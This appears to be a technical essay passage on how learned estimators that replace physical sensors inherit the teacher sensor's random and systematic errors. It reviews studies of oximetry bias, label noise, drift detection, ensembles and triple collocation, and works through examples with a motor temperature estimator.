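Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, tested how such errors affect a model. They collected 163,396 pairs of oximeter and arterial values, taken no more than five minutes apart, from 34,252 intensive care patients in the United States. They then trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used the oximeter reading or the arterial value. One task was to predict whether the patient would die in hospital.

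The models differed most for patients whose oximeter readings had the largest errors. Where the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model with arterial values identified 63% of the cases that ended in death, and the model with oximeter readings identified 59%. Where the oximeter read too low, the oximeter model identified more of these cases. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the oximeter model was more accurate for patients whose readings were too high. Martins and colleagues suggest that this is because most patients survive, so a model that makes patients look healthier is right more often. They found no statistically significant loss for Black patients as a group, and they note that race is an imperfect substitute for skin tone.

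These results show that a sensor's errors can pass into a model and harm the patients whose readings are wrong. But the models used the oxygen value as an input, whereas a learned estimator would use it as the training target. A constant offset in an input, such as reading 2 points high in both training and use, does no harm because the model adjusts to it during training. The fall from 63% to 59% must therefore come from errors that vary between patients or measurements. If the oximeter were the teacher sensor, the estimator would also keep the constant part of its error.

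*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used an oximeter as the teacher sensor. It trained a neural network to estimate blood oxygen from breathing, using sleep studies in which volunteers wore an oximeter and a breathing belt. The network can monitor a sleeping person without touching them, because a radio device in the room can track breathing from reflections off the body. In 400 hours of radio recordings from 32 people, its estimates differed from an oximeter's readings by 1.3 points on average. This difference is smaller than the oximeters' average error against arterial blood in hospital patients, so it shows that the network reproduces an oximeter's readings well, but not how close its estimates are to the true oxygen level.

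He et al. point out that breathing and radio signals have no intrinsic bias against skin colour. If breathing also contains no information about the oximeter's errors, the estimator can only learn their average over everyone in the training data. With the hospital figures, it would read about 1.7 points high for all patients. That would remove the difference between groups and improve readings for Black patients, whose oximeters read 2.6 points high. But patients whose oximeters were more accurate than the estimator would get worse readings.

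A designer could easily bring the difference back by including race as an input, because the estimator could then learn the larger offset for Black patients and reproduce it. Race is among the information that He and colleagues say is available when the model is in use, although the version they tested used only gender. Leaving race out may not prevent the problem. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* describes a model that uses bedside data, such as temperature and heart rate, to predict when an oximeter will read at least 3 points high. The model did less well on a second dataset, but an estimator with the same inputs could still learn part of the error.

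### Yes/no readings

Some teacher sensors give only a yes or a no, such as a technician who marks each motor as faulty or not. If yes is 1 and no is 0, a model trained with squared error learns the average label, which is the proportion of yes labels among cases with the same input signals. The logarithmic loss normally used in classification gives the same result.

Suppose that motors with certain signals are faulty 90% of the time, and the technician gets 10% of labels wrong in either direction. The share of yes labels is then

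0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

so the model learns a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.9. The mistakes occur at random, but they are not random error as defined here, because they do not average to zero. When the true answer is yes, a wrong label can only be too low. For motors that are faulty 10% of the time, the mistakes push the learned probability up, to 0.18.

Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, give the general formula. If there are K possible labels and a fraction ω of them are wrong, spread evenly over the other K − 1 labels, a true probability g becomes

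(1 − ωK/(K − 1)) g + ω/(K − 1).

With two labels, this is (1 − 2ω)g + ω. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the result rises with g and equals 0.5 when g is 0.5. The more probable answer therefore stays more probable after the mistakes, and a model that picks it loses no accuracy, given enough data. Olmin and Lindsten trained a small network on a simple two-class problem with 20% of the labels flipped, stopping early to avoid memorisation. It classified 98.4% of clean test cases correctly, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels.

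Label errors distort the probabilities much more. A model is calibrated if 82% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.82 turn out to be yes. In the technician example, 90% of those cases are yes. This matters when someone acts on the probability itself. If a factory stops any motor whose estimated probability of a fault exceeds 0.85, it will actually wait until the true probability exceeds 0.94. With 20% of labels flipped, the model would never report more than 0.8, so the factory would never stop a motor.

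If the factory knew the error rate, it could correct for the errors by solving the formula for g. But as Olmin and Lindsten remark, people seldom know the rate. The rate may also vary with the input signals, which can change even the order in which the model ranks cases. Suppose one group of motors is faulty 90% of the time and hard to inspect, so that 30% of its labels are wrong. Another group is faulty 80% of the time, with 5% of labels wrong. The model learns fault probabilities of 0.66 and 0.77, so it ranks the less risky group as riskier, although it still classifies both as faulty.

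Accuracy also suffers if the mistakes go mostly one way. If a technician misses 30% of faults but never raises a false alarm, motors with a 0.6 probability of being faulty are labeled faulty only 42% of the time, so the model classifies them as sound.

Some researchers have proposed loss functions that are robust to wrong labels, such as the absolute error. If a motor is more likely than not to be faulty, the output that minimises the average absolute error is 1, and flipping fewer than half the labels, at the same rate for faulty and healthy motors, does not change that. But the model then outputs 1 whether the true probability of a fault is 0.6 or 0.99. Olmin and Lindsten prove that the wider class of robust losses that includes the absolute error cannot guarantee calibration either. In their experiments, networks trained with these losses could still memorise wrong labels.

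### Noise and bias in inertial odometry

In most studies, the sensor's random and systematic errors are mixed. In *Self-Supervised Inertial Odometry*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added each type to the data separately. Inertial odometry uses an accelerometer and a gyroscope to estimate how a person or robot moves, without cameras or satellite signals.

The teacher in this study is a calculation that subtracts gravity from the measured accelerations and adds them up over a short window to obtain the change in velocity. Any error in the acceleration accumulates, so the result gets worse as the window gets longer. The longest windows lasted a few seconds. The student is a neural network that estimates the velocity at a given moment from a stretch of raw sensor readings. During training, it estimates the velocity at both ends of a window, and the training procedure minimises the squared difference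 between the change in its estimates and the teacher's result.

Qiu and colleagues compared the teacher and the student with true velocities on recordings of pedestrians. The teacher was more accurate over short intervals, but over 20 seconds its velocity change was wrong by 0.89 metres per second and the student's by about 0.14. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's errors differ from window to window while walking repeats itself, so the student learns the pattern of the motion and averages out the errors. Consistent with this, networks tested on a dataset they weren't trained on had at least 1.9 times the error of a network trained on that dataset.

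They then added artificial errors to the training recordings, retrained the network each time and tested it against true velocities:

| Error added to the accelerometer | Increase in the student's velocity error |
|---|---|
| Random noise, up to 0.5 m/s² | At most 9% |
| Constant bias of 0.1 m/s² | 39% |
| Constant bias of 0.5 m/s² | More than 300% |

A bias of 0.1 m/s² adds 0.3 m/s to the calculated velocity change over three seconds. Random noise mostly cancels within and between windows.

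This is good evidence for the difference between the two kinds of error, because the researchers controlled the errors and had true velocities for comparison. It is a less direct test of a learned estimator that replaces its sensor, because the student still uses the accelerometer and gyroscope as inputs, and the added errors affected those inputs as well as the targets. This may explain part of the result, since each recording had its own constant bias and the network can learn to recognise a bias that is present in its inputs.

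Small errors in the teacher's orientation input had the same effect as a biased accelerometer. The teacher uses the direction of gravity to subtract it from the accelerometer readings, and for the main results this direction came from each dataset's reference data. When Qiu and colleagues instead used a walking robot's own estimate of its orientation, the average tilt error was only 0.9°, but the student's velocity error rose by 29%. A tilt error of 0.9° makes gravity look like a sideways acceleration of about 0.15 m/s².

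The training targets also miss any constant error in velocity, at least while the device does not turn, because they contain only changes in velocity. On recordings of a small drone, the student's average velocity error was 0.42 metres per second, not far above the 0.34 of the same network trained on true velocities. But its position error was 9.0 metres instead of 3.7, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the effect of such a constant offset building up over time.

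The researchers estimate the sensor's bias at moments when the true value is known. When the device is standing still, its velocity is zero and the accelerometer should measure only gravity. They detect these moments automatically, take the average deviation as the bias and subtract it before calculating the targets. A similar estimate is possible for a motor that has stood unused overnight, because its magnets should be at the temperature of the surrounding air.

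Qiu and colleagues tried retraining the student on its own estimates, using targets that combined the student's velocities with the teacher's changes over many windows. One round reduced the velocity error by 4% to 11% on five of six datasets. But when they repeated the procedure on recordings of a four-legged robot, the error rose from 0.095 to 0.202 metres per second over 80 rounds. The procedure adds no new measurements, so each round copies the student's errors into its next targets.

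### Residual-as-Teacher

A model can also introduce systematic error when another model is trained on its predictions. An engineer might fit a large model to sensor readings from a test bench, use it to label road recordings made without the sensor, and then train a small model for the vehicle's controller on those labels. The large model's predictions are less noisy than the bench readings, but they have systematic errors of their own.

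*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) analyzes the trade-off for linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Relying more on the teacher's predictions and less on the original labels reduces the student's error from noise but increases its bias. In the paper's experiments with classifiers, a student trained only on the teacher's predictions gained nothing when the labels were clean, and gained more as they became noisier.

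Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose a way to avoid the bias. Instead of using the teacher to predict the target quantity, they use it to predict the student's errors:

1. Apply the student to the labelled data (here, the test bench) and subtract the labels from its estimates.
2. Fit the teacher to these differences.
3. Use the teacher to predict the student's errors on the unlabelled data (the road).
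4. Subtract a fraction of the predicted errors from the student's estimates, and refit the student to the result.
5. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The new method helps, for example, when the teacher predicts only half of any value it is fitted to. If the true value is 10, a student that copies the teacher learns 5 and stays there. With the new method, a student that starts at 0 has an error of −10. The teacher predicts −5, and subtracting the full prediction moves the student to 5. The error is now −5, so the teacher predicts −2.5 and the student moves to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. The teacher still underestimates the error by half each time, but the error keeps shrinking. If the teacher were too simple to fit some pattern in the errors at all, that pattern would remain uncorrected.

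Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference can be large. In their example, the teacher smooths its data too heavily, by a fixed amount. The worst-case error of a student that copies this teacher stays above a fixed level, no matter how many labelled examples there are or how well one tunes the student. With the new method, the error falls towards zero as the number of examples grows, at the fastest rate any method can achieve with the same data.

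The results with photographs were more mixed. Yamamoto and Wainwright trained deliberately small teacher networks on clear, labelled pictures, and students on pixelated or distorted ones without labels. Copying the teacher worked slightly better than the new method on mildly degraded images. The new method did better on badly degraded ones, and for one type of distortion its advantage was much larger with the more limited teacher.

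The method needs labelled data whose errors average to zero and unlabelled input signals from the conditions in which the student will work. It therefore corrects a teacher model's bias but not a teacher sensor's. If the motor's thermocouple reads 2 °C high, the differences in step 1 average to zero when the student also reads 2 °C high, so the procedure stops with that error still in place.

Correcting the sensor's own error requires labels from a reference measurement, but a few are enough for a constant offset. If the manufacturer measured the true magnet temperature accurately on 50 independent occasions and averaged the estimator's errors, it could estimate the 2 °C offset to within about √(5/50) ≈ 0.3 °C. Subtracting this estimate would reduce the total error from 3.0 °C to nearly 2.24 °C. An error that changes with load or speed would require reference measurements across the full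 range of both.

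## What changes once the sensor is removed

While the teacher sensor is in place, engineers can compare each estimate with a reading and see when the two start to differ. After they remove the sensor, the estimator keeps producing plausible figures even if they are no longer right.

Two kinds of change can make the estimator's outputs wrong. The input signals may leave the operating range, the conditions over which the engineers trained and checked the estimator. For example, a motor tested at moderate loads may later tow a trailer through the mountains. The relation between the signals and the target quantity may also change. With a worn bearing, the magnets might run hotter than before at the same current, speed and casing temperature.

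The joint distribution of the input signals X and the true temperature T is P(X) times P(T | X), and either factor can change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in P(X) virtual drift and a change in P(T | X) real drift. Virtual drift can also seriously degrade the estimates.

### Signals outside the operating range

Training determines an estimator's output only where there is training data. Suppose the magnets warm up by 0.004 °C times the square of the current in amperes, and the test bench covered currents from 50 to 100 A. The rise is then 10 °C at 50 A, 40 °C at 100 A and 90 °C at 150 A. A straight line through the two ends of the tested range gives 70 °C at 150 A, which is 20 °C too low. A decision tree would repeat its output for 100 A and be 50 °C too low. Inside the tested range the line is off by at most 2.5 °C, so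 a test on bench data would not reveal the larger errors outside it.

Engineers can detect this kind of change without the sensor, because they still have the input signals. The simplest check is whether each signal stays within its range in the training data. This misses unfamiliar combinations. For example, the bench tests may have covered full current and a cold casing, but never both at once. A more thorough check is to train a classifier to tell the estimator's training rows from recent ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on rows it wasn't trained on, the input signals have changed.

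If the new conditions appear only rarely in the training data, the engineers can give the rows recorded under those conditions more weight and retrain without any new readings. If the conditions don't appear at all, someone has to measure the target quantity again.

### When the relation changes

In the invented motor without its 2 °C offset, wear might make the magnets 8 °C hotter at any given current, speed and casing temperature. The estimator's error would then grow from 2.24 °C to √(5 + 64) ≈ 8.3 °C. But if the motor still went through the same mix of currents, speeds and casing temperatures, nothing the engineers record would change.

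Any alarm built from the input signals is a function of X. If X has the same distribution as before, so does every function of X, and the alarm goes off as often for worn motors as for healthy ones. An alarm that gives a false warning for 5% of healthy motors will catch 5% of the worn ones. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no combination of error scores computed from the inputs detects the change better than chance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this on models that score risks, and every indicator stayed exactly the same. This was certain in advance, because the test changed only the outcomes and the indicators depend only on the inputs.

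The relation between the signals and the temperature can change even if the motor does not. The estimator learns E[T | X], which averages over everything the signals leave out, such as airflow past the housing. If the test bench had a strong fan and the car has none, that average shifts.

Zheng and Rezazadeh (2022), in *Application of Neural Network in the Prediction of NOx Emissions*, trained a neural network to estimate gas turbine emissions of nitrogen oxides from nine signals. They used hourly data from a power plant in Turkey, training the network on the first three years and applying it to the next two.

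| Years | Share of variance explained | Average absolute error (mg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 (training) | 0.72 | 4.1 |
| 2014 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| 2015 | 0.05 | 9.6 |

By 2015 the network's predictions were hardly better than a constant equal to that year's average. Zheng and Rezazadeh attribute this to the ageing of the turbine, which is plausible, but they did not check how much the input signals had also changed. The size of the 2015 errors would be consistent with a nearly constant shift of about 9 mg/m³, with the same scatter as before. An ageing turbine could cause such a shift, and so could a change in the analyser that supplied the readings.

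Training on 60% of the rows from every year raised the explained share to 0.82 on rows kept out of training, so the nine signals still contained the necessary information. But those test rows came from the same years as the training rows, so the result is little evidence that the new network would have worked in 2016. Without an analyser, the operator could not have made the table.

### What the remaining signals can reveal

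Wear often leaves some trace in the input signals. For example, a worn bearing might also make the motor draw slightly more current. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixed changes as detectable without readings of the target. An alarm based on the inputs may then go off, but it doesn't measure how wrong the estimates have become.

The cause of a change also remains unknown, and the remedy depends on it. According to *What Changed?* (2026), the estimator needs retraining on new readings if the relation between the inputs and the target has changed, but if only the inputs have changed, retraining wastes readings and can make calibration worse. Detectors that monitor the inputs can report only a change in the inputs. Detectors that monitor the errors need readings of the target, and in the paper's tests they raised alarms even when the relation had not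 changed.

A monitor can miss even a large change. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) constructs an example in which the input and target are jointly Gaussian and the monitor scores each case by how probable the target is, given the input. If the averages of both variables move along the line that predicts the target from the input, the distribution of scores stays the same, however far the averages move. That monitor uses readings of the target, which a sealed motor does not supply, but any monitor that reduces several signals to a single score can miss some changes in a similar way.

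Other records can help where the input signals do not. In process plants, a soft sensor can become inaccurate after maintenance, a change of raw material or a new control policy, and new laboratory samples may take hours or days. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) proposes using a language model to infer the likely source of the current error from shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals. Possible sources include a biased measurement, a change of load or a change in the relation itself. This is consistent with the impossibility result because a note that someone has replaced a burner is not one of the estimator's input signals. Such a note is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it does not give the size of the error.

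### Two estimators of the same temperature

Engineers could also train several estimators and check whether they agree. Žliobaitė (2026) tested this idea in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* using a public air-quality dataset that contains the outputs of several chemical sensors, along with humidity and temperature. The target quantity was temperature.

She trained two linear regressions, both using absolute and relative humidity. Model A also used the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B used the ones for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She trained them on the first 60% of the rows in time order, skipped the next 20% so that the sensors' behaviour had time to change, and tested them on the last 20%.

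The two models performed similarly by the usual standards. Their mean squared errors were close, both on the training data and after the gap. To check calibration, Žliobaitė drew intervals around each estimate, with widths based on the training errors, and measured how often the true temperature fell inside. For both models, the results were reasonably close to the intended percentages. When she added random noise to the inputs, up to the size of the inputs' own variation, the two models' errors grew in much the same way.

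But when she subtracted one model's estimates from the other's on the same test rows, the size and direction of the difference changed systematically with air temperature. Random error would have scattered the differences around zero at every temperature.

Part of such a pattern could arise because one model's estimates are pulled more strongly towards the mean than the other's. That difference is small when two models have similar errors, so it probably does not explain the whole pattern. The use of linear models may matter more, because absolute and relative humidity together determine air temperature through a curved relation that a linear model can only approximate. Each model used its own pair of gas sensors to reduce the remaining error, and those sensors may have aged differently. A model with the right curve might not have needed gas sensors. The study is a single example with two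 models, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### Measurement stability

Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability. A learned measurement is stable if every estimator that counts as a legitimate way to measure the same quantity gives about the same value for the same observation. In her notation,

m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

for all pairs of estimators m₁ and m₂, all observations o and all contexts c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ pick out the input signals that each estimator uses, since two estimators may use different ones. Legitimate alternatives include retraining on a new sample or fitting a different set of sensors. An estimator of surface temperature would not count as an alternative to one of air temperature, because it measures something else.

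Testing a single estimator cannot establish stability. Žliobaitė advises developers to train several, report how much they disagree as well as how accurate they are, and prefer the more stable kind of estimator even if it is slightly less accurate.

She also argues that when two legitimate estimators disagree, we cannot call one valid and the other invalid, because the measurement itself is not well defined. This seems too strong for temperature, since a thermometer could settle the disagreement, and her test data included thermometer readings. Disagreement is most useful as a warning when no such reference is available, and it then puts a lower limit on the error. If two estimators differ by 6 °C, at least one is wrong by 3 °C or more.

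### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement between estimators does not limit how large their error can be, as Žliobaitė acknowledges. Suppose the motor's manufacturer trains five neural networks on readings from the sensor that reads 2 °C high. The networks start from different random parameters, but with enough data all five learn the offset, which cancels when their estimates are compared. The differences between the estimates shrink towards zero, while each network's total error stays at 3.0 °C.

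Errors from changes after training can also cancel when estimates are compared. If wear makes the magnets 8 °C hotter at the same input signals, all five networks' estimates are 8 °C lower relative to the truth than before, but they still agree with each other just as closely. The difference between two estimates depends only on the input signals, so the argument about alarms applies to it too.

Comparing estimators works better when they rely on different signals. One might use only the current and the speed, and another only the casing temperature. If a blocked cooling channel heats both the magnets and the casing, the estimate based on the casing will rise but the one based on the current and speed will not. The engineers would then know that something had changed, although both estimates would still contain the 2 °C offset.

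Estimators can also share errors that did not come from the sensor. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, using artificial data from a known curve. In one region, the curve swings up and down rapidly and the readings contain almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the swings in a similar way, so their estimates there agreed closely but were wrong. Their outputs also misclassified this shared error as noise in the data.

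Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such methods are fundamentally incomplete, because disagreement among the networks leaves out any error they share. It also captures only part of the remaining uncertainty, since all the networks learn from the same sample of data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable. In its experiments, the randomness of training appeared to be the larger part of the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which may explain why ensembles often work well. This finding is somewhat reassuring when the training readings are right on average.

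### One turbine with labels and 56 without

In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate nitrogen oxides for a whole fleet of gas turbines and to score how far each estimate could be trusted. They had operating signals from 57 turbines but emissions readings from only one.

The other turbines ran under different conditions. Four of the five signals the paper compares averaged lower than on the labelled turbine, by half to one of that turbine's standard deviations. All five varied more, most of them about twice as much.

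The estimator is a recurrent neural network, which processes a time series step by step. It takes 64 time steps of operating signals and estimates the emissions at the next step. Potts and colleagues first trained it on all the unlabelled data to predict the operating signals, so it could learn how turbines behave in general. They then trained it on the emissions readings from the labelled turbine.

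The trust score combines four signals:

- The ensemble spread is the variance among the estimates of several networks trained from different starting points.
- The predicted uncertainty is a standard deviation that the networks output along with each estimate.
- The learned confidence is a further output between 0 and 1. During training its target is exp(−e/5), where e is the absolute error in the original units of the emissions. An error of 1 gives a target of 0.82, and an error of 5 gives 0.37.
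- The distance from the training data is the Mahalanobis distance between the network's hidden state h and the average hidden state μ in training. Its square is (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), where Σ is the covariance of the training states, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training data varied little.

Potts and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict the absolute error from these four signals, using part of the labelled turbine's data. They converted the predicted error into a score from 0 to 100 and divided the scores into high, medium and low trust. A separate check counts the operating signals that lie outside the range seen in training.

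On the labelled turbine, estimates with higher learned confidence were more accurate on average. The mean absolute error was 0.202 over all estimates, 0.117 over the more confident half and 0.070 over the most confident 10%, apparently in standard deviations of the emissions. An operator of that turbine could therefore use the confidence to pick out the more accurate estimates. This ranking used only the confidence output, so it does not test the full trust score.

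For the trust score, the paper gives the following counts and errors:

| Trust level | Labelled turbine: estimates | Labelled turbine: average error | Other 56 turbines: estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 111,652 |
| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 128,825 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 9,346 |

The errors rise as trust falls, as they should. But the evidence for this comes only from the labelled turbine, where just 72 estimates, about 1%, have medium or low trust, compared with 55% of the estimates for the other turbines.

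The errors for the 56 other turbines are unknown because those turbines have no emissions readings. Potts and colleagues can show that the indicators change in the expected direction. The prediction intervals were nearly eight times as wide on the other turbines, even for sequences that passed the distance test. Lower trust scores also went with larger errors in predicting the operating signals, which the researchers could check. They describe the score as a calibrated estimate of reliability, not a direct measurement of accuracy.

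The missing readings matter most for estimates with high trust scores. Suppose one turbine has a worn burner that produces 30% more nitrogen oxides without affecting the temperatures, pressures and speeds. The four signals would not reflect the extra emissions, so the wear would not lower the trust score. The network can treat turbines differently because it takes each turbine's identity as an input, but for 56 of them it learned only from operating signals, which cannot show how a particular burner affects emissions. The networks in the ensemble also all learned from the same analyser on the same turbine, so they can agree and still repeat its errors.

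A low trust score is therefore a reasonable basis for caution, but a high one is weaker evidence that the estimate is right. A trailer of analysers like the one Eastman parked beside its boilers could take readings for a few days at several of the other turbines, covering all three trust levels, to test whether the ranking holds there too.

### When a controller acts on the estimates

An estimator can also cause such changes itself. If a controller acts on the estimates, their errors affect what the machine does next, and so affect the input signals the estimator later receives.

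Suppose the motor's test bench had a safety cutoff that reduced the current whenever the thermocouple read above 90 °C. The recordings then contain hardly any rows above 90 °C. In the car, the controller instead raises the current until the estimate reaches 90 °C. If the estimate is 8 °C too low, the controller heats the magnets to 98 °C, where the estimator has had almost no training and its error may be even larger. A flexible model will also learn that a sudden drop in current often means hot magnets, because the cutoff produced such drops in the recordings. In the car, the current drops in the same way when the driver lifts a foot off the pedal, even if the magnets are cool.

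Blowing and sucking air through a wall can reduce friction if it opposes the motion of the fluid just above. A controller that does this needs the fluid's velocity a short distance from the wall, where no practical sensor can sit. In *Offline accuracy is not enough*, Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026) trained a neural network to estimate that velocity in simulated turbulence from the friction forces on the wall. On test data from a flow controlled with the true velocities, the correlation between estimate and truth was 0.987.

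When the controller used the estimates instead, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five control cycles and to zero within 15 to 20. The simulation broke down soon afterwards. The wall forces contain little information about the smallest eddies, so the network's estimates at that scale were in effect guesses. These hardly mattered in the offline test, because the smallest eddies carry almost no energy. But the controller fed them back into the flow through the wall. The energy at that scale grew about a hundredfold within ten cycles and distorted the wall forces from which the network made its next estimate.

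Smoothing the estimates over time only delayed the breakdown. In a comparison with simpler linear estimators, it doubled the time before breakdown from 33 to 66 time units, out of the 1,000 that a working controller needs, and made the estimates less accurate. Filtering out the smallest scales and adjusting the strength of the others to match the training data stopped the breakdown. Friction then fell by 14.6%, compared with 22.7% for a controller with the true velocities. The flow had settled into a state still unlike the training data.

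Cavallazzi and colleagues therefore retrained the network twice, each time on data from the flow it had helped to produce. After the second round, the reduction held steady at 19.7%. Each round of retraining needs the true velocity above the wall as its target. The simulation provides this at every step but a wall sensor does not, so their suggestion that the procedure is attractive for laboratory experiments with only wall sensors is doubtful.

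Roboticists also train controllers from the start to work without measurements that are available only during training. In *ARTMANIP*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught a robot hand to open and close knives, lighters, staplers and tongs while holding them. They first trained a controller in simulation using the object's exact position, mass, friction and joint angle, which a teacher network compressed into a short vector. A student network then learned to estimate that vector from the initial grasp and the recent history of the hand's own joints, because a real hand cannot directly measure the object's friction.

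During training, the student's own estimates drove the controller. If a poor estimate made the hand lose its grip, the student trained on examples of the slipping object, with the correct vector as the target. Had the teacher's vector driven the controller, the recordings would have contained mostly good grips, and the student would not have encountered the results of its own mistakes until it was in use. The approach resembles DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell), in which the student acts, the teacher labels the states the student reaches, and the labeled states are added to the training data. *BRACE* (Harithas, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses DAgger for a humanoid robot that walks on slopes and carries loads without a map of the terrain or a measurement of the forces on its hands.

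With 12 real objects, Yang and colleagues' hand completed at least one cycle of opening and closing in 257 of 300 trials, without further training. They had selected the five most promising grasps for each object in simulation. With simulated lighters new to both, the student averaged 1.4 cycles per successful grasp and its teacher 4.2. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the information that the student lacks. Their further experiments varied other parts of the method, so they do not show how much the student gained from acting on its own estimates.

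The robot's teacher also got its data straight from the simulator. Unlike thermocouple readings, these data had no random or systematic error within the simulation and were available for every state the student reached, however unusual. A manufacturer can imitate the procedure only while the real sensor is still attached. It would let the controller run on the estimates while the thermocouple keeps recording, retrain the estimator on the new recordings, and repeat until the errors stop changing. Plants usually start by running the estimator alongside the sensor without letting it control anything, but this would not produce the states that arise when the controller relies on the estimates.

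## How to check an estimator when the sensor itself is wrong

Developers usually test a learned estimator on sensor readings that they kept out of training. This test measures how well the estimator predicts them. Developers need more information to determine how close the estimates are to the target quantity, and some errors don't show up in the test.

### Comparing estimates with held-out readings

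In the invented motor, the estimates and the readings share the sensor's 2 °C offset, so the average difference between them is zero. The typical difference is √(5 + 9) ≈ 3.7 °C, where 5 is the variance that the input signals leave unexplained and 9 is the variance of the sensor's noise.

Most of this difference comes from the sensor. Engineers who know that the noise variance is 9 can subtract it from 14 to recover the 5, which corresponds to an error of 2.24 °C. The offset raises the estimator's total error to 3.0 °C, but the engineers couldn't discover this from these data.

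The subtraction is sensitive to the noise figure. If the sensor's data sheet listed a noise level of 3.5 °C instead of 3 °C, the engineers would calculate 14 − 12.25 = 1.75 and believe the estimator was accurate to 1.3 °C. They can check the figure by mounting two identical sensors side by side. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the difference between their readings has twice the noise variance, which is 18 here. The result also depends on the number of held-out readings. With 100 independent readings, the variance of 14 has a standard error of about 2, so the estimator's own error could easily be from 1.7 to 2.6 °C.

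Comparing models with the teacher sensor can make the worse of two models look better. An estimator that always gave the true temperature would have a mean squared difference from the readings of 9 + 4 = 13, barely better than the learned estimator's 14. If the sensor's offset were 3 °C, that difference would rise to 18, and the engineers would reject the perfect estimator in favour of the model that had learned the offset.

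### The ceiling on R²

Many papers report R², the share of the variance in the readings that the estimates explain. It equals 1 minus the mean squared difference divided by the variance of the readings. The motor's readings have a variance of 100 + 9 = 109. An estimator that followed the true temperature exactly, apart from the constant offset, would still miss the noise, so its R² would be

1 − 9/109 = 100/109 ≈ 0.92.

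No estimator can do better on new readings unless it can predict the sensor's errors. The learned estimator explains 95% of the variance in the true temperature, but only 95/109 ≈ 87% of the variance in the sensor's readings.

A noisier sensor lowers the ceiling on R². If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 °C, the ceiling would be 0.50 and the same estimator would score 0.475. An R² below 0.5 can therefore come from an excellent estimator and a noisy sensor, or from a poor estimator and an accurate sensor, and the noise level is needed to tell which. The ceiling also depends on how much the temperature varies during the test. With the original noise level, if the motor ran so steadily that the true temperature had a variance of only 25, and the signals still left 5 unexplained, the ceiling would be 0.74 and the estimator would score 0.59, although its errors in degrees would be the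 same as before.

An R² above the ceiling usually means something is wrong with the test. If the sensor's errors last for many rows and the engineers choose test rows at random, nearly every test row has neighbours in the training data with the same error, and a flexible model can reproduce that error. Holding out whole recording sessions prevents this. A high score can also mean that an input signal predicts the sensor's faults, as the vibration signal did in the loose connector example. The sensor may also be less noisy than the engineers thought.

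### Triple collocation

With a third set of readings, engineers can estimate the noise instead of looking it up. This method, called triple collocation, goes back to Stoffelen's 1998 work on ocean winds, which no instrument measures accurately enough to count as the truth. Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, note that comparing a product with an imperfect reference generally overstates the product's error, because the difference includes the reference's error too. The motor's 3.7 °C likewise includes both errors.

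Suppose the engineers add a second, different sensor to the motor, with a noise level of 4 °C and therefore a noise variance of 16. If all the errors are independent, the variance of the difference between any two sets of values is the sum of their error variances:

| Pair | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|
| Estimator and first sensor | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Estimator and second sensor | 5 + 16 = 21 |
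| First sensor and second sensor | 9 + 16 = 25 |

The engineers can observe only the totals, but three totals are enough to find three unknowns. Adding the two totals that involve the estimator counts its error variance twice and each sensor's once. Subtracting the third total removes the sensors, so the estimator's error variance is

(14 + 21 − 25)/2 = 5.

The same calculation gives 9 for the first sensor and 16 for the second. NWP SAF, a European facility for the use of satellite data in weather forecasting, describes a visual version that plots each pair of instruments against each other. The plot with the most scatter leaves out the most accurate of the three. In the motor, the two sensors disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the estimator, so the estimator is the most accurate.

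The method needs a fair amount of data. With 100 independent sets of readings and Gaussian errors, the estimator's error variance of 5 has a standard error of about 1.8. With 20 sets the standard error is about 4, and the calculation can easily produce a negative variance.

The method also needs instruments on the same scale. If one sensor reads 10% too high, its disagreement with the others grows with temperature. Stoffelen's full version therefore estimates a scale factor and an offset for each instrument relative to a reference instrument. Any error in the reference's scale or offset carries over to the others. If the second motor sensor reads 2 °C lower than the first on average, the engineers know that the two disagree, but they need other evidence to decide which to believe.

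### When the estimator has learned from one of the instruments

The most important assumption here is that the errors are uncorrelated. A learned estimator can meet it for random error if the test rows are independent of the training rows, because the noise in a new reading is then unrelated to the estimate. But its training makes it violate the assumption for systematic error, because it learns the teacher sensor's systematic errors.

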